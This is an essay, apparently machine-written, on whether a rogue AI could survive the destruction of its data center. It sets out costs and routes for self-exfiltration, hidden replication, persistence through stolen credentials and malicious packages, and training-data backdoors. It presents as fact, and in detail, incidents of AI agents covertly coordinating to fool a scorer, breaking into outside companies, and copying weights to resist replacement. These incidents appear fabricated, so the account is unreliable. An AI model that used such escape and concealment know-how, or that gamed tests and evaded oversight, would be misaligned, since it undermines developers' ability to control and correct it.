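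The study is good evidence that agents in charge of a service may make more copies of themselves than anyone wanted, but much weaker evidence that they would try to escape. Starting more instances is the normal way to fix an overloaded service, and in the second situation the agent could not complete its task without doing something similar. All the copies stayed on the cluster, so destroying the facility would have destroyed them too. For closed models such as Claude, the agent copied only its software and settings, and every new instance depended on weights that never left the developer's servers.

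A few tests have come closer to measuring whether a model would try to take its own weights. In one from 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found memos saying that it was misaligned and that a new model would replace it. It tried to copy what it took to be its weights in 2 percent of cases, according to a passage Willison quotes in *OpenAI o1 System Card*. Air and colleagues cite another 2024 experiment, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Depending on the conditions, it tried to take its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. They also note that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Whether a model tries to take its weights therefore seems to depend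 heavily on what it has been led to believe.

### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Breaking out of a test environment does not give such a model its own weights, because an escape normally begins on the machine that carries out the agent's commands, and the agent's software usually runs on different computers from the model.

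Readers of *But have the weights left the server*, a July 2026 post, said of the OpenAI incident that an escaped agent trying to take its own weights would have to get into the developer's inference or storage servers, which are likely to be far better protected, and then send a terabyte or so past whatever limits are in place. Claude models also escaped during security tests and reached outside systems, but Anthropic says those tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

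An agent may get its software out of the facility but leave the weights behind. It can then keep working by sending requests to the developer's servers, but it stops when those servers do. Destroying the main facility, or simply blocking the account, would do more good here than in any other case.

The developer of an open-weight model has already published the weights, so an AI doesn't need to smuggle them out of the facility. Nobody knows how many people have downloaded them. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often. A cap on outgoing traffic at the first site would not have slowed these downloads.

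If a rogue AI runs on an open-weight model, destroying its data center removes one of an unknown number of copies of the weights. The AI's notes and the results of any special training would be lost if they were stored only there, but they can be much smaller than the full weights and so quicker to send elsewhere beforehand.

Palisade's experiment also suggests a mixed case, in which a closed model installs an open-weight model outside the facility and leaves it instructions. The closed model would then have a successor without copying its own weights. The successor would be less capable, at least for now. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its runs, while the Qwen model it installed succeeded in 19 percent. But open-weight models are improving too. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 on this test two months after GPT-5.4's release, and it can run on a single accelerator chip.

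### Whether a closed model has taken its own weights

As of early December 2026, no closed model is publicly known to have copied its own weights out of its developer's systems. Developers take the possibility seriously. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation".

It is unclear how much the lack of a known case proves. *But have the weights left the server* argues that whenever an AI escapes, the developer should have to show that no copy is running elsewhere, even if a copy seems unlikely. One commenter replied that there was no reason to suspect a leak, and that an AI moving through OpenAI's own systems would set off many more alarms than one attacking an outside company. Others answered that OpenAI had taken days to notice the escape.

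The demand seems reasonable, because a company that tracks its outgoing traffic should be able to meet it with fairly little effort. Anthropic set a partial precedent after contractors misused access to some of its models in the spring of 2026. The company stated explicitly in its risk report that nobody had taken any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That statement covers only one incident, and the misuse was by people rather than an AI.

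OpenAI has not reported that any weights left its systems in July. A research model was behind most of the break-in, and by July 23, OpenAI says, staff had reported shutting down everything that ran on that family of models. On July 29 they shut down another version, which they had found still running on the company's own systems. OpenAI then moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. New keys protect the copies OpenAI still holds but would have no effect on a copy that somebody had already decrypted.

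## What a surviving copy needs to keep running

A dormant copy, meaning stored weights that nobody is running, does nothing by itself. For it to run again, a person or a program has to load it onto suitable chips, power them, connect them to a network and keep paying the bills. Each of these needs gives defenders a chance to stop a copy that survived a strike on the main facility, and the chance is much better with a large model than with a small one.

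### Fitting a model into memory

A model can produce tokens quickly only if its weights are in memory attached directly to the chips that run it. Nvidia's H200, a widely used graphics processing unit (GPU), has 141 gigabytes (GB) of this memory. A 1-terabyte model therefore needs at least eight H200s, which together hold 1,128 GB.

Even eight chips leave only 128 GB for everything else, mainly the intermediate results that the chips keep for each conversation so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. If a long agent task needed 10 GB for this, the server could run about twelve such tasks at once, which may be plenty for a rogue AI, though far too few for a company with millions of customers.

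A model with 27 billion two-byte weights takes up 54 GB and fits on one chip. Palisade Research ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, an Nvidia GPU introduced in 2020. In November 2026, Willison posted about running the newer Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop.

### Compressed and divided models

If the available chips can't hold a model, one option is to compress it, usually by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Using half a byte per weight instead of a whole one shrinks the 1 TB model to 500 GB, which fits on four H200s.

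Compressing a model introduces rounding error in its weights. One byte can represent 256 different values and half a byte only 16, so many weights that used to differ slightly become identical. A well-compressed model often answers ordinary questions nearly as well as the original, though quality tends to fall sharply below about half a byte per weight. Compression harms agents more than chatbots because agents' mistakes accumulate. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 82 percent of its tasks. At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes only 37 percent.

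The other option is to divide the model among several machines, which leaves the weights intact but makes the model run more slowly. The chips inside one server share the work on every layer of the model (one stage of the calculation) and exchange results many times for each token. Internet connections are much too slow for that. Machines in different places can instead hold successive blocks of layers and pass their results from one machine to the next.

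The amount of data is manageable. In a very large model, a machine might pass on about 33 kilobytes per token, so a 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry around 380 tokens a second. Delay is a bigger problem. If the data makes ten hops of 50 milliseconds each, every token takes at least half a second, and the next token in that conversation can't start until the last one is complete. A 10,000-token reply then takes at least 83 minutes, compared with a little over three minutes on a single server producing 50 tokens a second.

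The machines can work on other conversations in the meantime, so their total output might still be fairly high. But an agent this slow would struggle to react to defenders. Losing one machine also stops all the work unless another machine holds the same layers.

### Electricity, a connection and money

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100 chip. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), 15 million of these need over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 700 watts each. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, because of cooling and other equipment. Eight chips would therefore need about 11 kilowatts, as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9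 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than 150,000 times as much. Although an inspector can hardly miss a gigawatt complex, electricity use alone would rarely reveal a single copy.

A surviving copy also needs little bandwidth once the weights are in place. An agent that exchanges mostly text could manage with a mobile phone connection.

Money is harder for a surviving copy to get. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported rental prices on November 28 of $6.88 an hour for an H200 and $2.95 for an H100. At those prices, the two examples compare as follows.

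| | 1 TB model | 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | eight H200s | one H100 |
| Power, including overheads | about 11 kW | about 1.4 kW |
| Rent per day | $1,321 | $71 |
| Rent per year | $482,000 | $26,000 |

The small model costs even less to run. In mid-November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed single cards with 96 GB of memory at about $0.80 to $1 an hour. For the large model, buying may make more sense than renting. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts the price of an eight-GPU H200 server at roughly $400,000 to $500,000, about a year's rent.

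An AI that breaks into other people's machines may not have to pay for computing power. Jack Clark describes a research prototype that ran open-weight models on the machines it had compromised.

Replacement parts are a minor expense as long as somebody sells them. IntuitionLabs reports that used H100 GPUs sell for $6,000 to $22,000. Getting parts becomes a serious problem only if the industry stops making them.

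### Who has the chips

A surviving copy would be easiest to search for if a few companies owned all the hardware that could run it, and a few companies do own most of it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the 29 percent outside the five comes to nearly 6 million. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million, not counting smuggled chips, according to an Epoch estimate that the newsletter *Weekly* (2026) quotes. Dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, known as neoclouds, probably own the largest share of the rest. Other companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories also own chips.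 If each chip had an H200's memory, one percent of those 6 million could run about 7,000 copies of the 1 TB model.

The smaller owners are also buying heavily. Tunguz (2026) calculates in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that neoclouds and AI developers bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data center products in its latest quarter, compared with $60.1 billion for the largest cloud companies. These figures somewhat overstate the smaller owners' share of new computing power, because the largest cloud companies also install chips they design themselves.

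A chip's owner also may not know what it is running. Most of the largest operators rent out chips to other companies, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. A surviving copy could be running in an Amazon or Microsoft data center as a paying customer's ordinary workload.

Very few chips were free to rent in 2026, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by spring, customers had taken all the on-demand capacity for every type of GPU. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some had renewed H100 contracts through 2028. AI developers have also kept reserving capacity at neoclouds. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under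 pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda.

Single chips are easier to find. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes an October survey that found 34 providers advertising H100s, at a median of $3.53 an hour. So the shortage is a real obstacle to an AI that wants thousands of chips but does little to stop one that needs eight. The obstacle is also unintended, and it will go away if supply catches up.

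### The rogue replication scenario

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considered whether AIs could meet all these needs by themselves. Its essay *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* describes a model that gets out of its developer's control through theft, a leak or its own escape. Copies of the model earn money and spend it on chips to run more copies. They spread over many sites so that the authorities can't shut them all down.

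METR considered email fraud against businesses as a source of income. If rogue AIs took 5 percent of that market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR did not expect sellers' checks on their customers to keep the AIs from getting chips. After consulting experts, it also thought that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers. It found no decisive barrier to a population of AIs that could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

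The upper end of that range looks expensive at late 2026 prices. An income of $100 million a year would rent about 200 servers for the 1 TB model. If each server runs a dozen tasks at once, they could support around 2,500 agents. Reaching millions of agents would take a far smaller model, far more money or a lot of stolen computing power.

METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority than other dangers. It was unsure how much harm such a population would add to what criminals and governments could do with similar models, and AI that speeds up AI research inside a company seemed more pressing. Growth would also make hiding harder, because using two hundred servers to commit fraud would leave many bills and victims.

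Two years on, the evidence is mixed. Palisade's chain of copies across four countries showed that agents can copy themselves, at least against easy targets. Agents have done less well at earning money. In a test described by Wiblin (2026), who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing over four runs. The $5,000 would have rented the eight-GPU server for just under four days, so a copy of a large model that did no better would have run out of money by the end of the test.

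That result suggests that income was the weakest part of METR's scenario in spring 2026, though stronger models have come out since and fraud may earn more than honest business. An AI can avoid needing income by using chips without permission instead of renting them, or by having a human accomplice pay the rent.

### Falling behind newer models

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of safety research at OpenAI, argued that an escaped model would probably become outdated and lose influence relative to newer models. Building better models takes a very large number of GPUs and world-class skill in machine learning, and the developer it escaped from has far more of both. The escaped model could try to train itself to be smarter, but it would then face the same unsolved problem as its developers, which is how to make sure the new model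 has the intended goals.

He did not think an escape would be harmless, and wrote that it would probably be impossible to reverse.

The recent growth of computing power supports him. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year through 2025, to around 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The 1,600 chips that could be rented for $100 million a year are about a thousandth of that. If OpenAI kept up this pace, rogue AIs that added no chips would have about a four-thousandth of its computing power within a year. The world's total tripled in 2025, and if that continued, a rogue population would have to triple its computing power every year to keep its share.

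Models also become outdated quickly. Claude Opus 4 rarely got a copy working in Palisade's test, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually did. Someone who stole Opus 4 on its release day would have had a second-rate agent by the following spring.

The argument is weaker now than in 2023 in one respect. An escaped AI can download a successor instead of training one, because open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind the best closed ones. Its agent software, stolen credentials and notes would carry over to the new model.

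Whether an AI survives having its model replaced depends on where its goals come from. If they come from training, the new model may not share them, and Leike's point about alignment still applies. But if they come from written instructions, as in Palisade's experiment, where each agent passed on its prompt, very little is lost by changing the model.

Falling behind newer models would also limit some harms more than others. An outdated AI is unlikely to take over a world full of better ones, especially if people are using those to look for it. But a 2026 model would be just as dangerous to a hospital with old software after a 2027 model came out. Leike's argument is a good reason to doubt that an escaped model would end up in charge, but it doesn't justify leaving one running.

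### Unauthorized copies inside AI companies

The largest supply of suitable chips is often the one the AI is already running on. A model could run unauthorized copies of itself on its developer's hardware without first copying its weights to outside servers or finding an income.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' unpublished information. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

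David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. According to Wiblin, Rein found gaps that could have let an agent run about one copy of a frontier model unnoticed. But an agent has to do many things to achieve anything substantial, and Rein expected it to be caught within days or, at most, weeks. The company could then undo most of what the agent had done.

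The agents' judgment was much worse than their programming. METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 plans that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that would not, and the models could barely tell them apart. A copy would need this skill to survive for long, inside a company or outside.

METR had in mind agents with a fairly mundane motive, which was to finish their tasks or appear to. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a particular older model to solve a problem, but the account it was given had run out of credit, so it searched online for a free model and used that. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra computing power for a task has little reason to keep it once the task is over.

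METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its finding may already be out of date. The OpenAI incident that summer partly tested that finding. The shutdown eventually worked, which is consistent with the finding, but the first attempt missed a version of the model even though OpenAI was searching its own systems.

A developer can't cut the power to a copy on somebody else's machines or inspect the records there. The developer has to ask the owner, who may be slow to answer or may refuse. METR's reassuring conclusion about shutdowns applies only to copies that have stayed on the developer's own machines.

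### Chips, power grids and the people who maintain them

A copy with money or stolen access can get what it needs from the ordinary economy for a few years, but to run for decades it needs that economy to continue existing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses this dependence to challenge Yudkowsky's scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone on Earth in the same second. The group argues that an AI that did this in a world like today's would probably doom itself as well.

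People run the power stations, and they make and install the parts that keep breaking. GPUs last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key companies around the world at each step. Their engineers learn much of what they know on the job from other engineers. This knowledge isn't written down, and rival organizations have found it very hard to copy.

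An AI could perhaps learn to do all this, but AI Impacts argues that it would have to try before it could be confident of succeeding, because a plan that hasn't been tested in a real factory is risky. Capable robots would help less than one might think, since most people can use their hands well but can't make a chip. People could probably tell if a superintelligence was practicing by making its own semiconductors or running its own power grid, even if they couldn't tell whether it was lying about its goals.

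One reader replied that the essay misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. Estimates of the surviving hardware and power partly support this objection. If just one in a thousand of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 still worked after ten years, that would leave 20,000, enough for 2,500 copies of the 1 TB model if the chips had enough memory. Electricity would run out much sooner, because a grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks. But the 27-billion-weight model needs only about 1.4 kilowatts, which some twenty solar panels and a large battery could supply in a sunny place. An AI running on that setup could wait and perhaps learn, but it could not repair much, and each failure would leave it with less working hardware.

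AI Impacts also considers whether an AI might persuade or force people with the skills it needs to work for it until it acquired those skills itself. It thinks this would be difficult because there are so many of these people in so many countries. That seems right for an AI that has revealed itself. But a hidden AI wouldn't need anyone's loyalty, because the engineers at a chip factory don't know who will end up using each chip and would keep supplying the AI by doing their normal jobs.

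This is therefore a fairly strong argument that an AI that wants to last would not suddenly cause human extinction, and AI Impacts does not claim much more than that. It accepts that an AI without long-term goals, or one willing to destroy itself along with everyone else, would have no such reason to hold back. An AI that depends on the economy could also still do harm on a smaller scale. The agent in the cyber firm's case could extort money from hospitals for years without endangering chip factories, and an AI could help start a war, or kill a great many people, and still leave enough of the economy intact to supply it.

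A surviving copy needs electricity, which people can withhold. They can switch off a single known server, but if copies were running in unknown places, they could cut the power only by also cutting off everyone else on the same grid.

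## Access, code and data left in other systems

Unlike a copy of a large model, a stolen password doesn't need eight expensive chips or somebody to pay for them. It works until the owner changes it, even if the AI that stole it is no longer running, and anyone else who finds it can use it. Several other things an AI might leave in outside systems, such as a small program or an altered file, cost as little to keep and don't depend on the data center the AI ran in either.

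### Leftovers that act alone and leftovers that wait

How much harm something left in another system can do after a strike depends mainly on whether it still needs instructions. Two attacks by human hackers illustrate the difference. Both went through a software supply chain (the programmers, build systems and download servers that software passes through on its way to users).

In June 2017, Russian military hackers put malicious code, later named NotPetya, into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread from computer to computer and made their files unreadable, without further instructions from anyone. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Destroying the hackers' own computers an hour after the release would have prevented almost none of it.

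In 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in an update to network software from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organizations installed the update. The code contacted a server and waited for orders, and the hackers went further into the networks of only about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. After the discovery, the security firm FireEye, Microsoft and the web company GoDaddy took over the server's internet address and used it to switch the code off. FireEye warned that this would not remove the hackers from networks where they had already added other ways in.

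An AI could leave either kind behind, and it could also leave data that affects other AIs:

| Leftover | What happens once the AI is gone | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Password, key or account | Nothing, until somebody uses it | The owner changes or deletes it, or it expires |
| Program that waits for commands | It keeps checking and receives none | The owner removes it or rebuilds the machine |
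| Script with a built-in task | It carries on with the task | The owner finds and removes it |
| Altered software package | It runs wherever people install it | The registry withdraws it and every user removes it |
| Altered training data | It can affect any model trained on it | The developer removes the data and retrains |

A strike on the data center does none of the things in the last column. For the first two rows, it may still be enough in practice, as long as nobody else gets the password or starts sending the commands.

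### How OpenAI's agents got out

The best-documented case of an AI leaving things behind in other systems is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

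Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents that were stuck on these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents were not supposed to discuss anything with each other, but during training in May they began leaving notes for each other on the package server, at first to ask for missing files. By late June, agents had administrator access to the server. An alert on June 27 led staff to the improvised message board, but the responders on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy use brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, put a rebuilt server into service on July 6 and resumed testing the next day. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes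 after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them found the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of these later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to fool the program that scored their tests. They thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, and hoped to find clues about it in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had never set up such a check.

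Agents also used the board to pass work to one another. The agent that started the board gave a later agent a file of its research so far, and the later agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents set up what METR calls "trip-wires", which sent information back to the board after the agents that set them had stopped running. These were also left behind, but they stayed on OpenAI's own systems.

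### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 9, agents found a leaked login for an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account until July 13 to store stolen credentials and attack code. Also on July 9, they took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for reaching other systems. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

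The next day, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production machines. Within 13 hours they had gone from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents left a small program on the machines they had taken over. It checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. Like the SolarWinds backdoor, the program relies on commands from outside. If the agents stop writing them, it keeps checking and does nothing else.

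The agents also came close to leaving the NotPetya kind. On July 13, agents used a stolen key to change code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories and propose merging it, which set off an automatic test run. No one merged the change into the product. Inside OpenAI, agents had replaced the package server's stored copy of a trusted software image with their own version. Any test machine that requested the trusted image could have received theirs and run it automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

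The attack then faded, mostly for reasons unrelated to what its victims did. A large share of the agents stopped running early on July 12, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported an attack by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies worked out that the system was OpenAI's. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in a separate investigation. Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were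 investigating the same incident.

### A different model finds the keys

That separate investigation had begun with an alert on July 19. The cause of the alert is more relevant to whether an AI can be switched off than the break-in itself.

On July 13, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its administrator passes. With the key, they could make passes that the server accepted as real. They left the key material and code for using it in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

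Six days later, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found this material and used it to get administrator access again. This would have worked even if the agents that stole the key were no longer running. The new agents also didn't need a hidden program on the server, because they could make a new pass whenever they wanted one. A defender who searched only for hidden programs would have missed this way in.

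On July 19, agents went beyond the package server, took control of the surrounding cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. They also created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The first alert came at 12:03. An agent solved its assigned hacking task at 17:34, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

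### What the clean-up involved

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. Later they removed the package server from that research environment. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main research model and any models derived from it, but found one more version running on July 29.

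Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to change their access tokens. To work out what the agents had touched, it analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

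All this was for an attack that lasted a few days, at two companies that had good logs and cooperated with each other.

Neither company reports that any OpenAI weights left OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's technical report describes stolen credentials, private datasets and source code, and a signing key that agents sent to an outside site, but it does not expressly rule out stolen weights. Hugging Face lists only limited internal datasets and credentials among what the agents reached, and it could not have seen a transfer that bypassed its systems. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and having their own weights elsewhere would not have helped them do that, which is probably better evidence that no weights were taken.

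Hugging Face also found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it verified that its published software was clean. This was perhaps the most important finding, because many developers download from the platform. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings have limits. For example, the agents may have had the access to ship an unauthorized package even though none shipped.

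### If the data center had been destroyed on July 14

Nobody proposed bombing OpenAI in July, so the effects of a strike can only be inferred. Suppose an attack on July 14 had destroyed the package server and every machine running OpenAI's research models.

The strike would have stopped the agents still running and removed their message board. It would also have prevented the events of July 19, though their main victim was OpenAI, whose research systems the strike would have destroyed anyway. Hugging Face would have gained very little, because it had cut the agents off the day before. To spare Hugging Face, the strike would have had to come by July 10, when the company did not know anything was wrong and OpenAI's responders believed they had fixed the problem.

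Some of what the agents left behind would have had no further effect. Any program still on a Hugging Face machine that checked for commands would have kept checking every five seconds and received nothing. The agents' access to the Modal customer's application would have gone unused. The forged administrator passes would have been for a server that no longer existed.

Other people could also have used some of the access and data left behind. The login for the Organization 1 account was in a public archive before the agents found it, so anyone else who found it could have opened the account and taken the Hugging Face credentials stored there. By July 20, Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI asked about. Until it replaced the others, a criminal or an agent could have used them. Agents had also put some of their results in public datasets, where a person could have read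 them without touching the compromised machines, as at least one group of agents did with results that others had collected.

But the package server was quite possibly in a different building from the models, since OpenAI ran part of its research environment on a public cloud. In that case, a strike on the models would have left the server intact, along with the signing key and the instructions for using it. OpenAI would presumably have resumed its work at another site with another model. If that model had used the same server, it could have found the key as the model on July 19 did.

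A strike would also have made the clean-up harder. OpenAI later gave METR the message board's contents and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and why, though many of the records had small gaps. Without these, Hugging Face would have had only its own logs. Those logs included the name of OpenAI's package server and the Organization 1 account, which would have given it a lead but not a list of everything the agents had copied.

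Switching off the models on July 14 would have stopped the same agents and preserved the evidence. Somebody would still have had to clean the package server before running another model on it.

### A package on 15 outside systems

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own records, starting on July 23 (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). A week later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Of the 141,006 test runs the company checked, six were involved, four of them against the same organization (Willison, 2026).

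The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player hacks into a practice target to find a hidden piece of text. The test environment was not very secure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet.

One model got into a production database, and another scanned about 9,000 targets. The third published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded it.

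The package is the clearest case so far of an AI leaving something behind that no longer depended on it. A registry is a public library of code, and programmers' machines often download packages from it automatically. Once the package was on the registry's servers, other systems downloaded it from there. It did not need accelerator chips, so the shortage of suitable machines that limits an AI's self-replication would not have limited it. Shutting down every Claude model would not have removed the package from the registry or from any of the 15 systems.

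The AI was in a sense switched off when the test run ended, so anything the package did on those systems afterward, it did without Claude. The registry can withdraw the package to prevent new downloads, but the owner of each system has to know about the copy already there and delete it.

CyberScoop reports that two of the three organizations had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that none of them had detected it, and that Anthropic had yet to reach one of them when it published. The earliest incident took place in April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic started looking.

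The three models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its targets were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noticed that it seemed to be on the open internet but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the 2026 system date as proof. The newest of the three, an unreleased research model, stopped.

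On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

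In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of what Mythos 5 had faced. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. Each time a model took a harmful action, it had first stated that its environment was simulated. Because this was true, the test can't show what the models would do on a real network. But Mythos 5 had convinced itself of the same thing when it was false, so the newer models' reasoning offers little reassurance.

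### Training data for later models

An AI might also influence later models through their training data. Developers train models on text from the public internet, records of what earlier models did and, increasingly, examples they have earlier models write for training. If an AI slips something harmful into that material, destroying its data center would not remove copies stored elsewhere. The harmful material would have no effect until a developer trained a model on it, perhaps months later.

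A small amount of poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to give a simple backdoor to models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a more complicated behavior may well need more documents.

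Developers screen training data, and whether harmful data can get past the screen probably depends a good deal on where the AI is. An AI that left documents on the web for a future developer to collect would not know what screen the documents had to pass, or learn whether they had passed it.

An AI that the developer already uses to write training data would be much better placed. If it could see which of its examples the screen rejected, it could rewrite those and try again.

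Developers may not be able to counter poisoned data by adding clean data. In the backdoor experiment, Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on far more clean text, and about 250 poisoned documents were still enough to create the backdoor. Clean data might also make some problems harder to detect. Suppose every poisoned example contains a certain cue and shows bad behavior. If a model trains only on these examples, nothing teaches it that the behavior depends on the cue, so it may misbehave generally, and tests would probably reveal this. If it also trains on similar examples that lack the cue and show good behavior, the cue distinguishes the two sets, and the model could learn to misbehave only when the cue appears.

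That possibility makes it harder to clean up after a rogue AI. A developer could train the next model on a mix of suspicious and ordinary data, test the model and find nothing wrong because none of the tests included the cue. Leaving out everything the AI might have written is safer, but the developer must be able to identify it.

OpenAI's incident was a less deliberate example. The company trained its main research model while agents could reach the first message board. In early July it took down the server that held the board and blocked the old methods of passing notes, but on July 8 agents running this model found a new one. What the model had learned in training was stored in its weights, so taking down the server did not remove it.

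It is uncertain how much the old messages contributed. OpenAI thinks the habit came mainly from legitimate training with a teamwork tool, which rewarded agents for collaborating and carried over to situations where they had no such tool. Its later review of one training run found that improvised communication between agents did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. No agent had to plan this, because training rewarded the behavior when it worked and the finished model kept it.

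A later model might pick up a habit or a backdoor from training data, but that would not mean the earlier AI had survived in it. The later model would not have the earlier one's memories or credentials, and it would have no particular reason to carry on the earlier one's plans unless the data gave it one. In the Hugging Face incident, the signing key that one model's agents left on a server was far more immediately useful to the next model's agents than anything in that model's training.

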